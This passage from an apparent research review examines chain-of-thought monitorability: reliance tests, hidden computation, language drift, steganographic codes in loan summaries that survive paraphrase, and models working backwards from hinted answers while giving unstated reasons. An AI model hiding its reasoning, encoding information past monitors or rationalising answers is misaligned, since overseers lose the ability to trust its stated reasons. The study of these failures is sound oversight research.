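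*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by asking four models the same questions in eight languages. The researchers replaced one word in the reasoning with its opposite and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. On questions that mainly require knowledge, replacing the word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has much less text available for training. On questions that mainly require reasoning, reliance didn't rise consistently in languages with less training text.

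This supports the idea that models rely more on their text when they can't recall the answer. But only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, compared with 97% in English, so the comparison may leave out many of the hardest cases. Within a single language, the models didn't rely more on their text for answers they were less confident about. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on its text, and developers need to know whether it has another way to reach the answer.

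### What a high or low score supports

A high score is good evidence that the text affects the answer for a particular model, task and type of change. An overseer can expect some errors in the text to cause errors in the answer, and may be able to prevent those by correcting the text. But the score can't show where the text came from, since even the loan model would score 100% on an editing test.

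Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether reliance scores can identify an honest explanation. They made two versions of a model by changing a fact it uses, such as Rihanna's occupation. One version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer, so both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A useful test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the version being tested. Tests that cut the text short, insert mistakes or replace the text with dots often did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues chose two of these tests for their training experiments because Zaman and Srivastava had found them among the most reliable, but even the best tests may be weak.

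Results also vary between models. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) checks several tests against labels that mark individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Scores of 0 mean chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. On AQuA, inserting mistakes scored 54.0 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Deleting steps scored 40.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and −2.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test that works on one model therefore may not work on another.

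A low score means the test found little sign that the text affected the answer, so we need other evidence before treating the text as an explanation. An accurate record of internal reasoning can also score low, so a low score doesn't show that the text is false. When the test deletes only one step, a low score also doesn't show that the model could have answered without the text.

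## Computation that the written steps leave out

A model may do much of the work of reaching an answer without writing it down, even when changing its written reasoning reliably changes the answer. This *hidden computation* happens in the model's activations. Some of it is unavoidable, because the model runs all its layers to produce each token, and the token shows only the result.

### How an answer can depend on half-written working

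Suppose someone buys 7 notebooks at £12 each and 5 pens at £3 each, with 10% off the total. Asked for the final price, a model writes "The notebooks cost £84" and then answers £89.10. That is correct, since 84 + 15 = 99 and 10% off leaves 89.10, but the model never wrote down the £15 for the pens or the £99 subtotal.

If a researcher changes the 84 to 94 and the model carries on in the same way, it will answer £98.10. Its answer follows the formula

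answer = 0.9 × (written cost of the notebooks + 15)

The model would appear to rely completely on its written reasoning in an editing test, because every change to the written number changes the answer by a predictable amount. But the model also uses the 15 and the 0.9, which its activations carry from the question to the answer without either appearing in the written steps.

A bottleneck that deletes the question before the model answers would expose part of this omitted computation. The model couldn't produce the answer from "The notebooks cost £84" alone, so training would push it to write more. But it could just add "the total is £89.10", a number it can work out internally while the question is still visible.

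### Errors that the model corrects without comment

Sometimes the text shows that the model did something it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues use the term *silent error correction* for cases where a model replaces a wrong value with the right one without explaining the change. In their example, the third side of a triangle changes from 16 cm to 13 cm. The model could have recalculated the side from the question or retrieved the familiar 5-12-13 right triangle from memory. Barez and colleagues say such corrections are frequent in multi-step maths problems, where models can draw on memorised knowledge.

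They also point out that the answer may still depend on the faulty step. Writing about the third side may help the model reach the addition, even if it never uses the 16. An editing test could then give opposite results for two lines of the same text. Changing the 16 to 17 would probably leave the answer at 30, while changing the 13 to 14 just before the addition would probably raise it to 31.

A careful reader can catch this kind of hidden computation without access to the model, because the two lines contradict each other. Barez and colleagues consider such a text partially useful, since the answer is right even though the steps leading to it may be wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are correct.

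On harder problems, the written steps can leave out a whole argument. Barez and colleagues cite work by Iván Arcuschin and others on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. Models occasionally made a nonsensical simplification or leap and still reached the correct solution, without acknowledging the error. Barez and colleagues class these cases as *latent shortcuts*, which they say researchers can detect only by examining the model's internals. That seems too strict for the Putnam cases, since a mathematician can see that a step doesn't follow. But the mathematician can't tell from the text whether the model remembered the solution or found a valid argument internally.

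### Explanations that the model gives afterwards

Jack Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using approximate and exact calculations in parallel. They studied the sum with attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another and the output. An approximate calculation can place the sum in the nineties, and an exact one can use the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that it ends in 5, which together leave only 95. The model's own explanation, that it had carried the one, looked plausible but didn't mention these parallel calculations.

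The model described its method after it had given the sum, so the description couldn't have influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues treat this case as a failure of chain-of-thought reasoning, but it doesn't test whether models rely on text they write before answering. It does show that a model can fluently describe a standard method when its internal process was different.

Writing down a method before answering can make the description true, because the model can then use what it wrote. If a model adding 36 and 59 writes "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1", it can use that carried 1 in the next step. A researcher could test this by changing the carried digit to 2. A model that follows its written method would then calculate 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 and answer 105. If it still answered 95, it would have either ignored the carried digit or corrected it without saying so.

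The addition case also matters for longer chains of thought, which may contain many lines like "36 + 59 = 95". Each line gives a result but not the method, which is harmless for a sum because anyone can check it. But a line like "the applicant's income is too low" is also the result of computation that nobody sees, and checking it against the application wouldn't reveal why the model wrote it.

### How much models can do without writing

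Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning by making it answer questions immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies this method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions covering maths, coding, knowledge and other areas. It reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, and the horizon of leading models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

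*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on the institute's tests of leading models before their release. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figures for maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems estimated to take those students about 6 minutes or less.

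The increase from 6 minutes to 40 is nearly sevenfold, which would take almost three years if the horizon doubled annually. The comparison is rough because Redwood Research's figure comes from many kinds of task, while AISI's comes from competition maths. Still, anyone who expected steady yearly doubling would probably have underestimated GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how hard a problem can be before the model needs to write anything. That limit matters to a developer who hopes to force the reasoning into the text. The figures don't mean that the model fits 40 minutes of human reasoning into a few forward passes. A student may spend most of that time on approaches that fail, while the model may recognise the type of problem and go straight to an approach that works.

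Redwood Research recommends that AI companies track this ability, and describes it as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it. One reason the true amount could be higher is that these tests measure only what a model can do before an immediate answer, while a model writing a long text can do hidden reasoning at many points along the way.

### Where the ability comes from

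OpenAI studied four influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The study used two indirect measures, namely how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase the second ability. The first improves with some changes to the architecture and with lower *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

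perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_t)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p_t is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4.

As a model gets better at predicting text, it plausibly also gets better at solving problems without writing out the steps, because ordinary text often leaves out the working behind a conclusion. To predict the last number in "she had 36 stamps, bought 59 more, and now has 95", a model has to do the sum internally. Pretraining reinforces this kind of computation wherever it helps predict the next word.

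The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at answering without a chain of thought. The evidence is correlational, and better models usually differ in several ways at once. But if the relationship holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because making models better at predicting text is one of the main ways they improve them. Training for reliance usually comes later. It may teach the model to answer from its written reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily remove the ability to answer without it.

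Extra layers let a model take more steps before it writes a token. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, report that leading models have about 100 layers, roughly as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Over the same period, developers had models do 10,000 times as much reasoning when answering. Models therefore gained serial steps by writing more rather than by adding layers. Vegesna and Dahal consider this inefficient and want to build networks with as many as ten million layers. Such networks would have much less need to write out their reasoning.

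A developer can also add depth by running the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a token. A model that runs a block of 50 layers four times can do up to 200 layers' worth of serial computation without writing anything. This design is called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth.

Shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used such a design, which could make some or all of its reasoning invisible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computational depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

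In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) doubts that looping explains why Astra writes shorter chains of thought. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer written steps. Within OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

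This is a reasonable explanation for shorter text, but AISI's result concerns problems that Astra solved with no written working. If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth probably doesn't fully explain that result either, and much of the gain may come from what the layers have learned to do.

### When the model can finish before it starts writing

Viteri and colleagues concede that a bottleneck can't stop a model from finding the answer as it reads and then writing a derivation that leads to it. They argue that hard problems take too many steps for this, but that argument gets weaker as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. They tested small models mostly on school maths and science, and GPT-6 Astra could probably answer most of those questions without writing.

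In mathematics, a written derivation may still be what the reader wants even if the model found the answer another way, because the derivation proves the answer if every step is valid. The problem is greater for questions where someone could argue plausibly for several answers, such as whether to refuse a loan, because a good argument for the decision doesn't show that the model used that argument to decide.

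The main counterargument is what Korbak and colleagues call the "necessity" to think out loud. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, it has to write down something that it then uses, so it can't start from the answer and compose a derivation to fit.

A simple model shows how much this guarantees. Imagine a problem that takes N steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model that can do at most k steps in a row without writing. The text must then contain at least

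⌈N / k⌉ − 1

intermediate results, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 steps and k = 5, the model has to write at least 11 of them. With k = 20, it needs only 2, and with k = 60 it needs none. Real problems aren't neat chains, and models do many things in parallel, but the direction is clear. As unwritten ability grows, the text can shrink to a few widely spaced results even on problems that still require some writing.

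Forcing a model to rely on its written reasoning guarantees that it writes down the intermediate results that later steps need. It also makes it harder for the model to correct an error silently, because a model that can't recalculate a value has to use the one it wrote, and a mistake there will affect the answer. But the model can still leave out the computation between two written results, such as the lookup it uses to add 36 and 59. It can also leave out how it chose its approach, if that choice takes few steps. That guarantee fails on a hard problem if the question contains a hint, because the model can work backwards from the suggested answer.

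The guarantee doesn't cover the loan decision, because going from "group 1" to "refuse" takes so little serial computation that the model never needs to write it down. The same may be true of many other decisions for which people want honest reasons, such as who gets a job interview. A model can make these decisions in a few steps, since the hard part is weighing considerations rather than doing a long calculation.

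A developer can at least find out where the guarantee might apply by asking the model each question with and without a chain of thought. If the model answers correctly without one, the bottleneck gives no assurance that the written steps produced the answer. If it answers correctly only with one, it probably needed some of the text, though the comparison can't show which parts.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

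Some researchers train models to reason without words, a method called *latent reasoning*. After each forward pass, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input instead of picking a token. It repeats this several times before it answers in words. Like writing out its steps, this gives the model extra serial computation, but it produces nothing that a person can read.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared latent and written reasoning in versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The latent models were trained with two methods. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors, and pushes its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector.

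On GSM8K maths problems, the model that answered immediately got 25.5% right, CODI got 55.5% and the model with written reasoning got 61.9%, so CODI's vectors provided most of the benefit of written reasoning. The order was reversed on the common-sense questions in ECQA, where the model that answered immediately got 68.3% right, CODI got 66.4% and the model with written reasoning got 62.9%.

Ferreira and colleagues then tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. They added the correct answer to the question as a hint, in a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint only if it gave a different answer without it. Detection is difficult because a monitor sees a correct answer and has to judge whether the model would have found it alone. Some of the models rarely followed hints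 at first, so the researchers trained all of them to follow hints.

A monitor's success depended more on the type of task and its access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. The most consistent monitor was a classifier that read the model's activations at the answer. In maths, monitors that read written reasoning could match it, because the calculation often led to a different number from the model's answer. Trained monitors did about as well in maths on latent reasoning that a decoder had turned back into text. On common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer, neither kind of text was as useful as the activations.

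Developers could still lose a lot by giving up written reasoning. The maths models had learned to write only equations, such as "3*400=1200", and the ECQA models wrote short lists of supporting facts. Neither format left much room to mention a hint, whereas leading models write in full sentences and sometimes mention hints. The models were also tiny, and the monitors did worse on a new set of common-sense questions.

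In the maths result, the written reasoning was useful because the answer didn't follow from it, and this mismatch exposed the hint. A bottleneck that forces the model to rely on its written reasoning removes such mismatches by making the answer follow from the text. To still reach the hinted number, the model would have to work it into the calculation. If the hint were correct, the derivation could also be correct and show no sign of the hint.

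## Text that helps the model by something other than its plain meaning

A model can write down everything its answer depends on and still mislead a reader, if the text affects the answer through something other than what its words say. This can happen without any concealment, as when a step that is wrong or belongs to a different problem still helps the model reach the right answer. During training, words can also take on meanings for the model that people don't recognize. In steganography, text that reads like ordinary writing about one subject carries hidden information about another.

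*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes drift from steganography. Its definition requires steganographic text to read as normal, coherent language with seemingly unrelated content, so a model that merely reuses words in a language of its own doesn't qualify. In experiments, training has produced encoded reasoning, the broader category of text that works by a code. But Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) report in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

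Tests of reliance can't distinguish any of these cases from honest reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a small model that referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Suppose such a model writes "the dog costs $30" and then uses 30 as the price of the grooming. If a researcher changes the 30 to 40, the answer changes, just as it would if the model had named the right thing. A bottleneck wouldn't prevent the mislabeling either, because the number is in the text. Similarly, if the answer depends on the tokens of an invalid step or a hidden message, changing those tokens changes the answer.

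### Steps that help although they are invalid

A program cannot easily check whether reasoning in ordinary language is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using computer-generated maths problems, for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut) and 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh also has 21 manatees. To find the organs per manatee, the model should add the ilea to the glands. If it instead adds the ilea to the number of manatees in each marsh, it gets the same total, but the program marks the written solution, or *trace*, as invalid.

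The researchers trained a GPT-2-sized model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, and nearly all of that half were invalid because a step used the wrong quantity.

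Some of these correct answers must be luck, but probably not all of them. The problems use remainders after division by 23, and zero comes up so often that a program answering 0 every time would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, the model gave 750 correct answers with invalid traces and 1,720 wrong answers. Even if every wrong answer also had an invalid trace, about 30% of invalid traces led to a correct answer, twice the rate from always answering 0.

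An invalid trace can still be an honest explanation if the model really did take the invalid step, such as adding manatees to ilea. Puduppully and colleagues say that their experiments don't measure whether the trace records the model's computation. They found that on problems longer than those in training, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the steps before it are valid.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Semantics* whether traces need to be valid to be useful. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a trace of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. For one set of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze came with a correct path but a record of a search through a different maze.

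Puduppully and colleagues also swapped traces between their maths problems. In another experiment, they kept each trace with its own problem but shuffled the words and numbers of its opening sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. No model trained on swapped or shuffled traces produced a valid trace.

| Traces in training | Mazes | Maths, 15 operations | Maths, 20 operations |
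|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | – | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | – | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| Swapped between problems | 83.3 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 10.0 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

In the mazes, an unrelated trace helped as much as a correct one. This doesn't show that the model relied on the trace's contents. A model that learns the swapped pattern exactly will write traces with no information about its own maze, so the trace would be useless if someone deleted the maze before the model answered. The benefit must come from something else, such as the extra computation the model can do while writing, or an effect of the traces on training.

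Swapped traces didn't help with the maths problems. Across all problems of up to 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces answered 81.7% correctly, compared with 87.6% for the model that wrote no trace. It isn't clear why the results for the two tasks differ so much.

The shuffled traces are better evidence that text can be useful without being readable. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model did far better than with no trace, even though the opening of every trace was jumbled. But the jumbled part still contained the right names and numbers, the later sentences were intact, and the model could look up the starting values in the question, so much of the benefit may have come from the readable part.

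Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers didn't reliably make the traces more valid. Valmeekam and colleagues first trained one model on correct traces of cave-like mazes, then applied this reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These small models had no language before training and learned a fixed notation from a single kind of problem. A large model has learned from human writing what "add" and "because" usually mean, and it has some tendency to use them that way. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a much larger model with ordinary pretraining, but they warn that its unknown training data could have affected the outcome. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly from their small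 models to leading ones is unwarranted. Experiments on small models can show that a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the written steps mean what they appear to mean, but not how often a large model's English steps improve its accuracy without meaning what they appear to mean.

### When words drift from their ordinary use

Sullivan and Koller measure how far a model π has moved from human language with

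LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a question x, and E_x is the average over questions. Nobody can calculate P, but the definition is enough to prove that training on fixed examples limits this drift, because the model has to stay close to the examples. Rewarding only the final answer sets no such limit, because the reasoning can change in any way that leads to equally good answers.

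Their most worrying theorem is that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They take this to suggest that, when training models on the hardest tasks, developers can't improve monitorability without harming performance.

The theorem is weaker than that, because the measure covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose a model writes exactly the reasoning people would write, and people then give the right answer 90% of the time. If the model gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. At 99.9999%, the drift is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model gets more certain, even though the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people usually fail at a task, a model that writes their reasoning and then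 answers correctly must be interpreting it differently. That is plausible for such tasks, but it doesn't apply to a model that is more reliable than people at something they can do.

Some evidence suggests that making a model's reasoning more readable can lower its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's report that its model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that discouraging this made the text more readable but lowered performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages, and that removing those passages considerably lowered performance. If Jose's finding is right, the models relied on text that people couldn't understand.

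Sullivan and Koller trained three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions. Other models then read part of each text, without the question, and guessed which answer its writer would give. For Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed less accurately from texts produced after reinforcement learning than from those produced after imitation, but this was not the case for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller think Qwen differed because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while the other two had to find new ways of reasoning.

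Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at using each other's texts after reinforcement learning than after imitation. This suggests that each copy had changed in a different way, and that a developer can't rely on one copy to interpret another's text.

But a reader who can't see the question may fail because the text leaves out information, even when its words keep their ordinary meaning. For example, "The notebooks cost £84" is plain English, but nobody could work out the final price from it. The models trained by imitation also had an advantage because they had learned to write complete solutions. The evidence comes from only three small models and one set of problems, so the link between new skills and drift is still a hypothesis.

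### Defining a code by who can read it

The traditional definition of steganography compares a message with innocent messages of the same kind. That doesn't work well for chains of thought, because nobody has a collection of model reasoning known to be innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what two readers can do with the text. The *receiver* is the model suspected of using a code, and the *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

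For each reader, they measure how much the text Z improves performance on a chosen task:

I(Z) = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

U is the best score the reader can achieve, such as its accuracy. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

Δ = I_receiver(Z) − I_sentinel(Z)

If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's 40-point improvement gives 0.75, the share of the useful information that only the receiver can use. Ordinary mutual information can't capture this difference because it includes all the information in a text, even if a given reader can't use it, as when someone who doesn't read French is given a French text.

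This definition doesn't require an intention to hide anything, so it also covers words whose meanings have drifted by accident. But it depends on the sentinel, and a gap may show only that the sentinel is less capable or isn't used to the style. In one test by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, a sentinel made the right loan decision only 47.8% of the time from another model's summaries. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, close to the roughly 70% possible without the code, so much of the original gap had come from unfamiliar writing.

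The gap also depends on the task. A sentinel may extract the answer to a maths problem but miss the model's remark, in the same text, that it believes someone is testing it. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance what kind of information they are worried about.

### Rewording the text

If a code depends on exact wording, paraphrasing the text should break it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues describe how Anthropic has used this idea by collecting reasoning from a model trained by reinforcement learning and having another model paraphrase it. The company then trains one copy of the original base model on the reasoning as written and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the wording may have carried something beyond its plain meaning. If both copies do equally well, the model that produced the reasoning probably didn't need a code.

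Both inferences may be wrong. The paraphrases may be worse because they omit ordinary reasoning steps. Equal results may mean that the code survived paraphrasing or that neither copy learned to use it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested how often codes survive paraphrasing. They trained models to reveal an applicant's nationality in loan summaries using six simple codes. Nationality determined the correct decision, and a model reading the unaltered summaries got every decision right. After a mild paraphrase, its accuracy was still 84% to 100% for five of the six codes. A more aggressive paraphrase disrupted the four codes that depended on formatting or wording, but accuracy stayed at 95% or higher for the two that depended on what the summary said about the applicant.

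The aggressive paraphrase also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. If a model's answer changes after a paraphrase like that, the model may be responding correctly to the altered meaning.

A more accurate paraphrase would not remove codes in the content, because it would preserve the meaning and any information the meaning conveys. If "income too low" is paraphrased as "her earnings are insufficient", the loan model still refuses the application. It would therefore pass a paraphrase test, and the test would not reveal that the model used the applicant's group.

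Paraphrasing is also informative only when the answer relies on the reasoning. If the question is still visible and the model could have answered without its reasoning, the answer will stay the same however the reasoning is reworded. Adding a bottleneck that forces the model to rely on its reasoning rules out this explanation for an unchanged answer.

### Giving the text to another model

If a model writes in a code that only it knows, its texts shouldn't help other models. To test whether Llama had developed such a code, Viteri and colleagues gave Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 the texts that Llama had learned to write for GSM8K problems, with the questions removed. As training made the texts more useful to Llama, they also became more useful to the other three. GPT-2 is old and much weaker, and could hardly decode anything sophisticated, so this is good evidence that Llama hadn't developed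 a private code for these problems.

Viteri and colleagues conclude that the texts "encode transferable reasoning steps". Transfer alone doesn't establish this, because another model can benefit from a text by copying the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models a problem along with longer and longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning. When the weaker models had to answer immediately on AIME, a difficult maths competition, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the text had stated the answer.

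Other conditions gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the text, probably because the weaker models already knew something about the subject. When Cheng and colleagues let the weaker models continue the reasoning on AIME, the figure was 88.1%, so the unfinished reasoning was useful even without the stated answer. A transfer test is more informative if the researcher removes the stated answer and lets the second model work from the remaining steps.

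The choice of second model also matters. *CoT-X* (2025) found that reasoning transfers better between models of the same family than between families. A second model from the same family may share the first model's peculiarities and be able to use text that people can't understand, so the test would miss the problem. A model from a different family may do badly even if the text contains no hidden code. Testing with several models from different families would be more reliable, but they would all still be language models with similar training. Viteri and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

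The biggest limit of transfer tests is that another reader can understand a text perfectly and still learn a false reason from it. In an experiment closely resembling this report's loan example, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. In the training data, the bank always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. They rewarded the model for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality.

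They then gave the summaries to the original, untrained model. It predicted the decision as well as the trained model did, with both at about 88%, so there was no steganographic gap. But when asked for the applicant's nationality, neither model could extract any useful information about it. Another reader could therefore predict the decision, but would have attributed it to the applicant's finances.

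The result might not last, because text that passes a transfer test at one stage of training may fail it later. In the earlier study on which the experiment is based, an untrained model could read the summaries at first, and a gap appeared only after much more reinforcement learning.

### Discouraging a code during training

Developers can also make codes less likely to develop, for example by using a KL penalty, as Viteri and colleagues do in Markovian training. If the original model would write a certain text with probability p and the trained model always writes it, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), which their method multiplies by 0.1. The penalty for a string with a one-in-a-million chance is therefore 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4. If the original model would write "income too low" for half of the applicants in group 1, and training teaches the model to write it for all of them, the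 penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, a twentieth as large.

The penalty also discourages all departures from the original model's habits alike, including better reasoning. Raising it to rule out subtler codes also makes it harder for the model to learn new methods, which is the practical concern behind Sullivan and Koller's theorem.

Another safeguard is to limit how much training can change what the model does after writing a given text. Anwar and colleagues do this alongside their mutual-information reward in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, and they explain why keeping the model's overall behaviour the same isn't enough. Suppose the loan model writes "income sufficient" and "income too low" equally often, and follows the first with an approval and the second with a refusal, 90% of the time in each case. If training reversed what the two sentences led to, the model would still approve half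 of all applications. A limit on its overall decisions wouldn't prevent this, even though "income sufficient" would now usually lead to a refusal and "income too low" to an approval.

A limit on what follows each sentence does detect the change. After "income too low", the probability of refusal has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of approval has risen from 0.1 to 0.9. The chi-squared divergence is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 − 1, or about 7.1, far above the limit of 0.4 that Anwar and colleagues used in their main code experiment. Such a limit therefore makes it hard for the model to give a sentence a new private meaning.

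The limit uses the starting model's usage as its standard, so a developer would need to apply it before words start to drift, or first check with other readers that the starting model uses language normally. Even then, the model can choose which applicants get which sentence.

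## Unstated reasons that shape the stated ones

A model can write its reasoning in plain English, include every step and base its answer entirely on that text, yet still give false reasons, because something it never mentions determined what it wrote. The loan model is designed to do this. Researchers have also found this behavior in real language models, both when they planted hints and when they asked ordinary questions.

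### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't do. The user claimed to have worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph showed that the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4. The next step would multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "4" or "divide by 5", the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model's reasoning ended at the new number. But when the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

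These experiments show where the 0.8 came from, but not whether the final answer depended on it. Changing the suggestion changes both the cosine and the answer, so the model may have multiplied 0.8 by 5 or copied the 4 from the user's message. A researcher could find out by replacing the 0.8 with 0.6 and checking whether the model answers 3. If it did, the answer would rely on the written cosine, but the text would still leave out why the model chose it.

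In this case a reader could catch the problem with a calculator, which gives the cosine as about 0.755 (in radians), but there is no similar check for a statement that a job candidate seems too senior for the role.

### Two routes from a hint to an answer

A model may take its answer directly from a hint, in which case its stated reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Or the hint may lead the model to write an argument that then produces the answer.

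Zaman and Srivastava measured both. They let p_h stand for the probability of the hinted answer, x for the question without the hint and x_h for the question with it, and c and c_h for the texts the model writes in each case:

Direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

Indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

E is the average over questions. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the text stays as the model wrote it without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the text is what the model wrote with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the text written with it, 25% with only the hint, and 40% with only that text. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

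In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, three small models were given prompts that included a line saying a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Even when the stated reasoning never mentioned the professor, the hint's indirect effect, meaning its influence on the answer through that reasoning, was above zero for every model and set of questions. The direct effect, which bypasses the stated reasoning, was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata attached to the question gave the answer. The indirect effect was generally larger when the only hint was a pattern of black squares marking certain options. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a hint that reveals the answer outright encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while a subtler hint influences the answer through the reasoning.

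Some of these texts may state the answer as well as argue for it, so part of the indirect effect could come from copying the answer. Either way, a bottleneck would remove the direct effect and leave the indirect effect in place.

### How often models admit to following a hint

Most evidence on unstated influences comes from hint tests, which add a cue to a question and, when the model's answer follows the cue, check whether its stated reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced these tests in 2023. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36%, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned them.

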